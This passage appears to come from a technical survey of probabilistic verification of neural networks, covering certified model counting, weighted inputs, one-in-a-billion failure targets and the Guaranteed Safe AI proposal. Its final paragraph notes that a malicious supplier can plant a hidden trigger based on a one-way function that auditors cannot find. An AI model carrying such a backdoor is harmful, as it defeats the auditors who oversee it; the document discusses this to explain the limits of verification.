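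Boetius and colleagues' guarantee isn't completely certain, because they don't account for floating-point rounding errors when they add up probabilities. They think the method could be extended to do so.

### Certified counts for binarized networks

A bug in the counter can also make a bound wrong. For binarized networks, a counter can now supply a certificate that a separate program checks.

In 2019, Baluta, Shen and colleagues tested their hashing-based counter without certificates and with a limit of 24 hours per problem. Yang and colleagues later used 960 robustness queries from that work with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Their new tools counted and fully certified 827 of the queries (86%), compared with 41 (4%) for the best earlier certified tools.

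The earlier counter had finished 663 queries, so certification was the bottleneck. Its certificate had to record, for every solution, a value for each of the many extra variables created by translating the network into clauses. The new solver doesn't need these variables.

A certificate lists the parity constraints used and the solutions that remained. The checker confirms that each solution is valid and requires a proof that no others exist. It can't confirm that the random choices were random, so the result is certified only "modulo randomness". During development, certification exposed a bug in the researchers' own solver that would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

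The certified guarantee is loose. At the settings used in these experiments, it puts the count within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with only 80% confidence.

Yang and colleagues also ran an exact counter, Ganak, on the same queries. It finished 424 of them, almost half, while ApproxMC finished 770 with the same kind of encoding.

### Inputs that aren't equally likely

Giving some inputs a higher probability than others doesn't change the complexity of counting much. If an input bit should be 1 with probability 3/8, a small circuit can compute it from three uniformly random bits by outputting 1 for three of their eight settings. Adding this circuit in front of the network turns the weighted problem into an ordinary count. The same method works for any distribution that a small circuit can generate from random bits.

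Branch and bound can add up the probability of each box instead of its volume. The method of Boetius and colleagues requires a formula for the probability of a box, which exists for independent inputs and many other common distributions. For correlated Gaussian inputs, they add a linear layer that produces the correlated values from independent ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also handle Gaussian inputs in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They sample points near the border of the violating region and use them to decide where to cut, which makes their tool up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound.

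Finding the right distribution can be harder than computing with it. Suppose two sensors each fail with probability 1%, and a violation occurs only when both fail. The violation rate is 0.01% if the failures are independent, but 1% if the sensors always fail together. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how to compute valid bounds when the probabilities or the dependence between inputs are only partly known. The method doesn't have an implementation yet.

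Corsi and colleagues showed how much the choice of inputs matters. They trained 25 agents to move around obstacles on a grid and tested each one for about 120,000 actions without a collision. They then used a formal tool and found violations in all 25, with average rates between 0.05% and 0.09% of the input space. When the agents started near these violations, they collided in roughly 1% to 2% of cases.

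At a violation rate of 0.05%, 120,000 uniformly random inputs would contain about 60 violations, and the chance of seeing none would be negligible. The test episodes must therefore have visited the input space very unevenly. The authors' conclusion that verification finds violations that extensive random testing misses does not extend to uniform sampling. Whether the violations matter depends on how often the agents will reach the states where they occur in use.

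### Failure targets such as one in a billion

Safety engineers often need much lower rates than these. Aviation regulators, for instance, aim to limit the probability of a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

If a controller makes one decision per second and a single violation could be catastrophic, the violation rate must be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per decision. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 10¹³ runs without a violation. At a million runs per second, this would take about four months, which is feasible for a small network. A model that needs a second per run would take about 340,000 years.

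The test inputs also have to match real use very closely. Suppose the target is one failure per billion hours, and the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs once in a million hours and always causes a failure. The real failure rate is then at least a thousand times the target, no matter how many simulated runs succeed.

A formal proof avoids the long test but still depends on the input model. Li and colleagues replace the unbounded Gaussian distribution with a large box that contains, say, 99.999% of its probability. Up to one in 100,000 inputs then stays undecided, so a bound of 10⁻⁹ would need a larger box. If violations are absent or confined to a tiny region, branch and bound may prove a bound that sampling could never reach, because it only has to show that everything outside that region is safe.

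*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes quantitative bounds for advanced AI systems too. A verifier would produce a checkable proof that a system meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of how the system affects the world. Unless NP = coNP, such proofs can't always be short, because some networks have no short proof even of "no violation". But a developer needs only one useful system with a proof, so this limit doesn't rule out the approach. The world model seems like the bigger difficulty, because the bound doesn't cover anything the model gets wrong.

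### Are trained networks easier than the worst case?

The hardness proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas. Networks in practice are trained for other tasks, so they might be much easier to analyse.

Boetius and colleagues trained networks to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then checked whether the predictions favoured one sex. With four input variables, the running time hardly changed between a network with ten neurons and one with 10,000. In the worst case, a 10,000-neuron network could have an extremely complicated border between its two answers. They warn, however, that the larger networks didn't perform better on this task, so their borders may have been no more complicated than those of the small ones.

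The number of inputs mattered much more. The tool took less than 30 minutes with up to seven variables but more than an hour with eight. It still did far better than trying all 2.4 billion combinations, but this growth is discouraging for images with hundreds of pixels.

Trained networks can also be hard to verify in practice. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) studies networks that predict how to run a power grid. It reports that for some constraints on generator output, the computed bounds became so loose that verification was impractical. Networks trained with a penalty on large worst-case bounds didn't have this problem, so developers can partly control how hard a network is to verify.

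Benchmarks probably make the tools look better than they are, because researchers choose networks that the tools have some chance of handling. ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons, while a large language model has billions of parameters. Even on a benchmark built for this kind of tool, 14% of the binarized queries had no certified count.

A developer who can't get a guarantee for one network can train another, use fewer inputs or restrict the precondition. An outside auditor has to analyze the network supplied, and a malicious supplier can build in a hidden trigger based on a one-way function. Good results on ordinary trained networks are therefore more reassuring for developers than for auditors.
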